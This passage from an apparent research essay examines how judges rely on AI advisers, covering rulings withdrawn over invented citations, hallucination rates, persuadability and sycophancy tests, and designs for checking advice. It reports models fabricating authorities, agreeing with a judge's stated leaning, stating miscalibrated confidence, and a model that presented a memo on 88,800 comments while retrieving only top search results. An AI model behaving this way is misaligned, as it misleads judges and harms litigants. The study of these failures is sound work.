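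The New Jersey ruling concerned a claim by investors that the company CorMedix had lied about one of its drugs. Judge Julien Neals issued it on June 30, and on July 22 the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the lawyers pointed to three cases whose outcomes the ruling had misstated. They also said that it had misdescribed what earlier courts had held about how investors can prove that a company knew its statements were false. The ruling also quoted words that the cited cases do not contain. By then, investors suing another company had cited the ruling in their own case, as Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reported.

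Neals (2025) explained the failure in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. A law student interning in his chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although both the chambers and the law school prohibited using it. The judge had announced his ban only by word of mouth. Draft opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. He wrote that this one was an early draft, mistakenly entered in the court's public record before that review.

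The Mississippi ruling was a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a court can issue before it has fully heard a case. Judge Henry Wingate issued it on July 20 in a suit by a teachers' union and others against state officials. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and referred to declarations (signed statements that serve as evidence) by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

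The defendants asked the court to correct the order, and a new version replaced it on July 23. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that the judge at first refused to explain the errors, which he called "clerical". In October, the judge disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to compile public information from the court file (Wingate, 2025). As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out without the usual review. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning.

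That distinction is hard to accept, because a court that makes a restraining order has to apply a statute to evidence. If the statute is misquoted and some of the witnesses do not exist, the reasoning may be sound in form but does not concern the actual case.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, attributes both withdrawn rulings to automation bias. This may be true of the clerk and the intern, who passed on the tools' output without correcting it, but the judges' letters suggest that their own failure was to issue drafts nobody had reviewed. If so, the rulings do not show what happens when a judge reads AI text closely and believes it. The Indian case is better evidence of that, since the judge used the tool herself and was persuaded by what it displayed.

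The letters are also the judges' own accounts, written after a senator began asking questions. Both judges describe the missing review in nearly the same words, and neither explains how an unreviewed draft came to be issued in their name.

Even a judge who reviews a clerk's work may look for the wrong mistakes. Experienced judges know that clerks sometimes miss a case or push an argument too far, but a clerk who works from the file rarely invents a witness. If the clerk used a language model, which can invent one, and did not mention it, the judge may trust the memo far too much, even though that level of trust would suit the clerk's usual work. A ban on AI can make this worse, because a judge who believes that nobody in chambers uses it has less reason to look for its typical errors.

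This hidden use could be widespread, because Jaitley and colleagues' survey of federal judges could count only the AI use in chambers that the judges knew about.

### When it costs something to disagree

A judge may notice that a tool is wrong and follow it anyway if disagreeing brings extra work or trouble. China's courts show how this could happen. China's Same Type Case Reference system finds similar earlier cases, analyses them and drafts a judgment. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the system in *JudgeGPT*, an article on courts in Brazil, China and the United States that is unrelated to the Pakistani assistant. They link China's wide adoption of such tools partly to the size of its court system and the pressure for uniform decisions.

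A Chinese judge who changes such a draft departs from both the software's suggestion and what other judges did in similar cases, which the draft reflects. That can be a good reason to hesitate, but whether the software treats cases as similar depends on which facts it compares. Two loan disputes may match in amount, contract and missed payments, but differ in that one borrower signed under threat.

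Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2020 requires Chinese courts to respond when a party relies on a "guiding case", one of the decisions that the Supreme People's Court has selected as models. The court must state in its judgment whether it follows the guiding case and why. When a party cites another similar case, the court may respond less formally. This duty to answer the parties' arguments is narrower than a duty to justify every departure from a software draft, though individual courts may demand more of their judges.

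A rule that requires judges to give reasons only when they depart from a draft encourages them to leave errors in place. If writing the explanation takes an hour and accepting the draft takes no time, a judge will accept every suspected error that seems to matter less than an hour's work. Each error may be small, but a court that decides thousands of cases will accumulate many. A judge who expects criticism for departing from the draft, or questions from a superior, will let larger errors pass as well. The Kentucky bail study found a related pressure to follow official recommendations, which gave judges some protection from blame.

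Making it harder for judges to disagree with an AI system may still improve decisions in courts where most judges do harm when they override it, as in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

### How common overreliance is

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest overreliance, and that judges do not seem to use automated systems as mental shortcuts. They add that this should calm fears of automation bias. Their reasons are that the Wisconsin trial found no significant effect on errors, that judges often override risk scores, and that the scores' influence in Virginia seemed to decline over time.

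The risk score printouts in Wisconsin and Utah changed few decisions, so they are unlikely to have caused many wrong ones.

The high override rates are much weaker evidence. Suppose 30 of a tool's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 at random. The judge looks independent but will, on average, follow 21 of the 30 wrong recommendations. Angelova and colleagues found something close to this for most of the judges in their study. The same judge can rely on the tool too much in some cases and too little in others, and each error makes the other harder to see in an average.

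The lack of a significant effect in Wisconsin has the same limitation. Some of the changes that the printout caused may have been corrections and others new errors, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest number of either.

The conclusion also covers only one kind of tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review, so their evidence does not extend to language-model assistants. A judge can easily ignore a risk score and still make the decision alone, but a draft left unchanged becomes the decision, and a judge who rejects it has to write another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Judges with heavy workloads have the most to gain from a ready-made text.

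The withdrawn rulings prove that overreliance on such text happens, but not how often. Twenty such rulings discovered in a year would be 1% of 2,000 rulings issued with AI help, but only 0.01% of 200,000. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted rulings, and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. R Street's figure that 17% of American state courts use generative AI does not help much, because a court counts as a user even if it only drafts emails with the technology.

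In March 2026 the Supreme Court of India described invented AI judgments as a problem of epidemic proportions, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. The case before it had begun with false material in a party's written submissions. Lawyers and litigants who cite invented cases add to the number of false precedents in circulation, but neither their errors nor the court's strong words show how often judges adopt such cases.

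Official statistics are missing even for the simpler problem of false filings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew of incidents in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in court documents, but that it did not systematically track them nationally. Finding false citations in judges' own rulings depends mostly on the losing side, whose lawyers have a reason to check the citations and can report what they find in an appeal or a motion. A litigant who has no lawyer or cannot afford to appeal may never learn that the precedent that decided the case does not exist.

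## How a language model behaves as a judge's adviser

False citations are the best-known fault of language models, but other behaviour also affects how far a judge should trust a model's advice. A model may favour the party with the better advocate, apply rules more strictly than a judge would, or lean towards a view the judge has already expressed. Researchers have mostly tested models without involving judges, so their results show how good the advice is but not how a judge would use it.

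### Invented and misdescribed authorities

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a plausible case name and page number can be likely even if the case does not exist. The way developers grade models adds to the problem, as Demir (2026) explains in *Commit or Abstain?*, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right gains by answering when

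p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k).

Most tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so any guess is worth making. If a correct citation earned one point, a wrong one lost five points, and no answer scored zero, the model should answer only when it has more than an 83% chance of being right.

In an early study, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about American federal cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, as cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Legal publishers then sold tools that search a legal database before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of their questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Lexis gave false or unsupported answers 17% of the time and Westlaw 33%, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*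 (2024). Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis, which left more room for error.

Those products date from 2024, and both publishers have since released new ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) has more recent figures for general chatbots. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations it produced. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist, or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a draft with 12 citations has a 56% chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors are independent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which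 the study did not cover.

These rates leave out real cases that a model describes wrongly. In one test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Software can help find such errors, but it also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 check them with search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines finding errors and avoiding false alarms, was 55.0%. That implies only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a judge's clerk would still have to look up every citation it flagged.

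Lawyers make mistakes too. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. An answer counted as accurate only if nothing in it was wrong. Alexi, one of the products, scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to Alexi's own press release. But the test covered questions typical of private practice and left out Westlaw and Lexis, the kind of product that American federal judges use most.

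Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, report that both publishers also declined to take part in other comparisons. In August 2026, Ho and Martin tried Westlaw's survey tool themselves, asking it to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania, it analysed a law on municipal pensions instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee, which has an open meetings law. Claude Fable 5, a general model, gave a more complete and accurate answer for at least seven of ten states, though it missed Tennessee's penalties. One query cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a legal publisher's name is a poor reason to trust a product more than a general model.

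Models also often choose an answer when none of the options is correct. Demir gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) a cited case stood for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, with GPT-6 Luna at 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81%. Demir tested mostly small, inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings, and larger ones may do better.

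### Persuasion by the stronger advocate

A judge who gives a model both sides' written arguments and asks who should win needs an answer that depends on the merits of the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on the advocate instead. They chose 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, because the disagreement showed that competent experts could reach either result.

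Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Models also acted as judges in 20 set-ups, some of which used the same models as the advocates. Each judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate, and picked a winner. The researchers ran 24,000 of these contests and assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge model that ignored the arguments would pick each advocate about half the time.

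If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, the measure of persuadability is

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n.

The gap between two advocates is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one wins 75 contests out of 100, the gap is 0.25. The average over all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge model. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of contests. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of contests against the weakest.

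The lowest averages overstate the effect somewhat. The formula doesn't account for which advocate won more often, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge model that chose at random would score about 0.04, which looks like a win rate of 54%. But the advocate's identity still had a statistically significant effect in all 20 set-ups.

Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* goes further than the study. Suttle and Lillis set no limit above which a model is too persuadable. A judge must be open to a good argument but must not simply agree with the more convincing advocate, and they call it a political question when influence becomes excessive. Suttle (2026) also says in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether the models are more persuadable than human judges, because finding out would require experiments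 on judges.

Lawyers may not agree with the judge models, or with each other, about which arguments are stronger. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, barely more than expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The models' ratings may partly reflect qualities that matter little to lawyers.

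Some of the influence was probably legitimate, since a better advocate may raise a legal point the judge would have missed. The researchers tested this by having two copies of the same model argue against each other, giving one a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore makes some difference, but the researchers could not separate its effect from that of style.

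A low persuadability score is not always good, as the results for five of the judge models show. In the first column of figures, the advocates had only the facts.

| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Winner changes when the order of arguments is reversed | Model changes its answer after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
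| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano changed its answer in 58% of contests when the researchers reversed the order, about as often as if it had picked winners at random. It seems the hardest to persuade in the first column, but it probably resisted the stronger advocate because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. The larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rarely changed their answers after a one-sided argument, which suggests they had formed a view of the case. Newer versions have replaced most of these models, so a court would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

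A judge can run a simple version of the order test by asking the question again with the parties' arguments in the opposite order. If the answer changes, the first answer deserved little weight. The test does not show whether the model favours the better-written argument whichever comes first, which is the greater danger when one party has no lawyer. A judge can make allowances for that party and ask questions to bring out a missing point, but a model that only compares the two texts may recommend deciding for the party that could afford a better-written argument.

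### Precedent and sympathy

GPT-4o did not respond to sympathy for the defendant in an experiment that Posner and Saran (2025) report in *Judge AI*. They gave it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which Spamann and Klöhn had designed for research on human judges. The materials came from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). There were four versions of the case, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

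Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The 31 American federal judges in the original experiment were slightly influenced by what the defendant was like. If they were spread evenly over the four versions of the case, only about eight judges decided each one, so their results are imprecise. The results also come from a single, unusual case.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner and his collaborators have since found the same pattern in other experiments. One involved a complex question of which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. Posner called the AI "a formalist" that simply followed the law.

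Posner and Saran do not think this counts in GPT-4o's favour. They argue, in a passage that the American bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They add that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case almost exactly as law students had. They reason that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

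That argument holds only if the professionals decided better, which the experiment did not measure. Experienced judges can still be wrong to depart from a rule or a score, as were the bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct. The reason for a departure matters more than the judge's experience. Leniency towards a young defendant can be lawful, as in Virginia's sentencing, but applying the wrong state's law is a mistake that a formalist adviser could prevent.

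Strictness is less of a problem in an adviser than in a replacement for the judge. A judge can take the model's answer as an account of what the rule requires, then consider whether there is a lawful reason to depart from it. The risk is that a finished draft won't mention this choice.

Sympathy can influence models in some settings. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors with different backgrounds and views in controversial criminal cases. The models' decisions depended partly on ideology and on affinity with the defendant, and an emotional statement by the defendant could help or hurt the defendant's case. The researchers had told the models what kind of juror to be, which may explain much of the difference from Posner and Saran's results. A court's instructions to its assistant could have a similar effect.

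A model that follows rules can still be inconsistent when the rules leave room for disagreement. Suttle describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models often changed their conclusions on hard legal questions when given the same facts and law again.

### When the judge reveals a leaning

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. In the dispute between the manufacturer and the supplier, the manufacturer emailed in June that it would accept late deliveries for the rest of the year, but it ended the contract in October because of three late deliveries. The judge asks whether it was entitled to do so. A good answer would explain that English law may hold a party to such a promise until it gives reasonable notice that it has changed its mind, so the judge should check whether the manufacturer gave notice.

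Suppose the judge asks the same question but adds, "The supplier was hopeless, and I'm inclined to find for the manufacturer." The facts and the law are the same, so the answer should be too. A sycophantic model might describe the email as a courtesy with no legal effect, leave out the notice requirement and call the manufacturer's case strong.

A language model can be sycophantic without flattering the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms besides open agreement. The model may omit an uncomfortable caveat, match the user's certainty when the evidence does not justify it, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects.

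Language models tend to agree with users partly because of how they are trained. Developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people prefer in comparisons, and people tend to prefer agreement, a finding that *Not One Belief* (2026) attributes to Sharma and colleagues. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a broader explanation. It tested models on factual questions with an added claim supporting an answer they would otherwise reject. The models often shifted towards that answer, whether or not the claim was presented as the user's own belief. If legal questions work the same way, a judge who hides a personal view may still bias the answer by pasting in one party's account of the facts.

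Tests on legal tasks show related behaviour, though mostly in models that advise or represent a party. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates consultations between a lawyer and a client. The models tended to start from the client's version of events and build legal support for it without testing it. Ho and Martin saw something similar when a model played an advocate in an appeal about TikTok. A question misstated the Supreme Court's decision in an earlier case, and the model accepted the error and reasoned from it.

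Suttle and Lillis tested whether models change their decisions when a user argues back. They first had each model decide a case without any arguments. They then gave it an argument for the losing side, both in a fresh question and, separately, as the user's reply to its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases with a fresh question and 55% with a reply, an increase the researchers attribute to sycophancy. For GPT-5.1 the rate fell from 17% to 11%, so the problem varies a good deal between models. With some models, if the answer changes after a judge objects, that is only weak evidence that the first answer was legally wrong.

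None of these legal tests had a judge state a leaning before asking the model, so the evidence on that situation is not specific to law. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models' replies to people involved in moral questions were more agreeable or more noncommittal than the models' own assessments of those questions.

A court could test its assistant by asking each legal question three times, once neutrally, once leaning towards one party and once leaning towards the other. Some of the leanings should be correct and others wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) explains that following a user's correct belief can improve an answer, so not every change is a fault. *FIGS* (2026) distinguishes pressure from new reasons. In one of its examples, a model has said that nobody has proved a delay was deliberate.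 The model fails if it changes its answer because the user insists, but it should change its answer if someone admits that the delay was intentional.

Sycophancy matters because it makes agreement less informative. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right about a question, and an independent adviser agrees with 80% of correct views and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's agreement raises the chance that the judge is right to

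(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%.

Now suppose a sycophantic model agrees with 90% of the judge's correct views and 60% of the wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance that the judge is right only to 78%, although the judge may feel just as reassured. Disagreement from either adviser lowers that chance to about 37%. But the sycophantic model disagrees only 40% of the time when the judge is wrong, compared with 80% for the independent adviser.

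Whether the judge decides before or after using the model affects this risk. In Pakistan, judges with targeted training more often decided the substance of a case first and then told the model what to write. This keeps the decision with the judge, but it also tells the model which conclusion to support, so the fluent reasons it produces are not independent evidence that the conclusion is right.

### Doubt, contrary arguments and unread documents

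A good adviser tells the judge when it has found no authority that fits. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer and write no text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions that had no right answer. But it also wrongly answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have one.

Two models together did better than one. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model called pplx-decider gave the same answer, and otherwise sent the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral (9.7 ÷ 9.0), which is surely true for a judge, whose mistaken ruling can make a party lose the case.

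The judge also needs the best argument against the view that seems right. A model that knows the judge's leaning may supply a weak one, so asking for each party's strongest case before revealing a preference is safer. Suttle and Lillis found that sycophancy in one-sided exchanges largely disappeared when models received arguments from both parties, because there was no single user's position to agree with. In the delivery dispute, a model that had read the June email would probably mention it if asked for the supplier's best argument.

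It is often hard to tell from a model's answer whether it has read a document. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to assess how well an agency had answered public comments on a decision to repeal American environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model found a collection of 88,800 comments, worked through more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with page references. Ho and Martin did not notice until they examined the record of its searches that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each one. The model could therefore have missed a comment that raised a decisive objection in unusual words.

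LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that several tools indicated when they could not find the right documents. A summary for a judge should also list the searches the model ran and the files it never opened. If the model in the delivery dispute had opened 900 of the 3,000 pages, the judge would know from this list that an email like the one from June could be among the other 2,100.

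## Ways of presenting advice so that judges check it

A judge with 20 minutes to check a long memo needs to know where to look. A list of unopened files helps, and designers have tried several other ways of presenting advice so that people accept correct advice and catch errors. All the experiments described here tested people outside the law, mostly online volunteers working on tasks such as logic puzzles. A judge with years of practice and a duty to give reasons may react differently.

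| Design | What the judge sees | What it should change | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A percentage or a label such as "high" beside each answer | The judge checks doubtful answers more closely | People follow confident advice more, even when it is wrong |
| Strengths and weaknesses | How often the tool is right in similar cases | Trust varies with the type of case | About as useful as stated confidence in one experiment |
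| Explanation | A reason for the answer | The judge rejects answers that rest on bad reasons | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
| Source links | A link from each statement to the passage behind it | Checking takes less time | Little direct evidence; highlighting similar passages had no clear benefit |
| Answer first | No advice until the judge has recorded a view | The judge forms an independent view | Helped with recommendations, but not clearly with false text |

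### Stated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 50 with a stated confidence of 90% and 50 with 60%. It is calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. In general, for every level p,

P(answer is right, given stated confidence p) = p.

If only 35 of the first 50 are right, the tool is overconfident at that level, because its stated confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 70%. Researchers often average such gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level, and call the result the expected calibration error. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

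A calibrated tool can still be unhelpful. A tool that is right 75 times in 100 and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the judge cannot tell from its figures which 25 answers are wrong. Nobody can test calibration on questions that have no known right answer, such as how large a damages award should be.

Language models also convey confidence through their wording, without giving a number. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide for judges, warns that these tools can sound confident even when they are wrong about the facts or the law.

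### When the confidence is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right in ten puzzles (50%), whereas people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

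The researchers called the confidence calibrated when right advice was labelled high-confidence or wrong advice was labelled low-confidence. In those puzzles, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were the wrong way round, it raised accuracy by only two points, which could have been chance.

Labeling advice as low confidence made people much more likely to reject it even when it was right. The researchers compared how often people whose first answer was wrong rejected right advice with how often they accepted it, using an index where a value above 1 means rejection was more common. The index was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. However, people whose first answer was right gave it up more readily for wrong advice when that advice was labeled high confidence.

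These results are weaker evidence about calibration than the paper suggests. The researchers knew the answers, so they could match each label to the outcome, which no real tool can do. A well-calibrated tool is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated in this study. The 20-point gain therefore shows what almost perfect labels might achieve. Every participant also saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

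Participants rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 on a four-point scale) than advice with low confidence (1.87). A court that chose between products by asking judges which they found more useful might choose the one whose advice is more overconfident.

### Warning people about the confidence

A court might try telling judges that a tool is overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested something close to this in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants said whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a tool's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. The tool was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

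In the first experiment, participants had no help judging the confidence figures. Those in the second learned at the start whether their tool was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also found out after each of ten practice tasks whether they had been right, and saw overall results at the end of the practice. The table gives the results of the 30 tasks that followed. The researchers call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse".

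| Average stated confidence | Misuse, without / with information | Disuse, without / with information | Gain in accuracy, without / with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% / 32% | 83% / 80% | 6.5 / 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 28% / 29% | 73% / 73% | 11.9 / 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% / 32% | 73% / 80% | 7.2 / 8.0 points |

Among people with the overconfident tool, 74% of those given the information noticed that the tool was overconfident, compared with 26% of those not given it. Those given the information followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, and the gain in accuracy did not measurably improve. For the underconfident tool, the information made no clear difference to behaviour.

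People with an overconfident tool came to trust its answers less, although the answers were as good as before. They could have subtracted ten points from each confidence figure and kept using the tool. Even at 70% accuracy, it did better than people alone, who got about 65% right on these photographs.

The warning came with the feedback, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. But people with the well-calibrated tool received the same kind of feedback and rejected correct advice no more often than before, so feedback alone seems an unlikely cause. The comparison is also between two experiments with different participants. Li and colleagues defined calibration only by averages, so a tool could state 60% confidence in its right answers and 93% in its wrong ones and still average about 70%.

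The simplest solution for a court is to correct the AI system's stated confidence before the judge sees it. If past answers given with 80% confidence were right 70% of the time, the screen should show 70%.

### Strengths and weaknesses

Another approach is to describe where the tool tends to go wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave 272 online participants a few facts about someone, such as age, education and hours worked per week, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a program that was right 80% of the time.

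The researchers trained a second program to find the kinds of people for whom the first one made mistakes. It sorted people into groups, so the display could show, for example, that the first program was right for 82.5% of similar people. The second program was only 66% accurate at telling the first program's correct predictions from its mistakes.

| What participants saw | Average share of correct decisions |
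|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the program's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and its confidence in this prediction | 82.5% |
| Advice and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice, each getting one or two more right out of 40. But when wrong advice came with a high figure, both groups accepted it more often than people who saw the advice alone. When the figure was low, they accepted it less often. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that half of the program's errors came with high figures. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people led to slightly better calibrated trust than showing stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

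Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which few judges ever do.

A description of a tool's weaknesses may still suit courts better than a percentage alone, because a judge can check whether the weaknesses apply to the case. For example, the Public Safety Assessment printout in Multnomah County could carry a note that its missed-court score is less accurate in felony cases. The judge already knows the charge and could tell whether the note applies. A figure for "similar cases" is harder to use if the judge cannot see what made them similar.

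### Reasons that are cheaper to check than answers

An explanation should help a judge reject bad advice, since a wrong answer ought to rest on a bad reason. The trouble is that a language model can write a good-sounding reason for almost anything. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and produces a convincing reason for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing reason, the judge should raise the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to

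(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 81%.

A judge who finds the AI's reason persuasive will probably become more confident in its advice, and so accept more of it, whether right or wrong. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting the words behind the advice led people to accept more right and more wrong advice, though it had a larger effect on how often they switched to a right answer. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people believe wrong advice, and another in which misleading explanations made people less willing to follow right advice.

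Now suppose the judge can test the reason, and that it passes for 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. If the reason passes, the same calculation gives a 97% chance that the answer is right. This kind of explanation helps because it is easier to verify than the answer itself.

In a claim in an English court for repayment of a loan, the tool might advise that the claim is too late because the loan fell due on 3 March 2019, the lender sued on 10 March 2025, and the limit is six years. The judge might have to search the whole file to find the two dates unaided, but can check the advice by opening two documents and counting the years. If the tool instead advises that a witness was unreliable because her account was "inconsistent as a whole", the judge has to go through all of her evidence to check that reason, which is no less work than deciding the question alone.

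Even the loan explanation is incomplete. The borrower may have acknowledged the debt in writing in 2021, which can restart the six years. The advice would then be wrong even though both dates were correct.

### Links to source passages

Links are the most direct way to make checking faster. If a link to the right page cuts the time needed to check a citation from 20 minutes to three, a judge can check 12 citations in 36 minutes instead of four hours.

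Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, describes using such links in *Judging AI* (2025). He had heard a challenge to the state's election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His chambers loaded the record into Merlin, a document-search product that used a language model. When he asked how people vote from their cars, it produced a summary within seconds, with links to the testimony. Where the summary seemed shallow, his staff clicked through to the transcript. He treated the summary as a starting point for finding evidence, and thought an intern's more focused version would have been better for pasting into an opinion. Schlegel, an appeal judge, also uses summaries that cite the record, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, and tells judges to double-check everything.

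A link helps only if the linked passage supports the statement. Some software picks passages whose wording is similar to the statement's, but similar wording can have the opposite meaning, as in "the buyer may withhold payment" and "the buyer may not withhold payment." A judge who reads only the highlighted lines can also miss an exception in the next paragraph.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested similarity-based highlighting with staff at a large company. The highlighting did not significantly reduce the harm from false AI text, and one participant complained that it nearly always missed the part of the document with the answer.

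### Answering before seeing the advice

The same experiment tested two ways of making people think before they saw the AI's text. Its 34 participants each answered eight personnel questions using a suggested reply and a reference document of about 550 words. Four of the eight suggestions were false. One group had to write their own reply first, another had to read the document first, and a third had the highlighting. Each participant worked with their group's design for half of the tasks.

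False suggestions clearly lowered the quality of the final replies, and none of the three designs significantly reduced that harm. According to the paper's introduction, the designs improved quality overall, but the result behind that claim was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.079). With about 11 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The designs also had limited room to help, because participants used the false suggestions in only 13% of tasks, compared with 92% for the correct ones. False text is fairly easy to catch when the document is short, but a court file may be thousands of pages long.

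Some participants still made mistakes. One, asked about using the company credit card for a private hotel stay, kept the AI's false "yes" and then added the correct rule, which is to use a personal card. Another participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's suggestion and adopted most of its false claim. A judge could make the first mistake by adding a correct paragraph to a draft without removing the one it contradicts.

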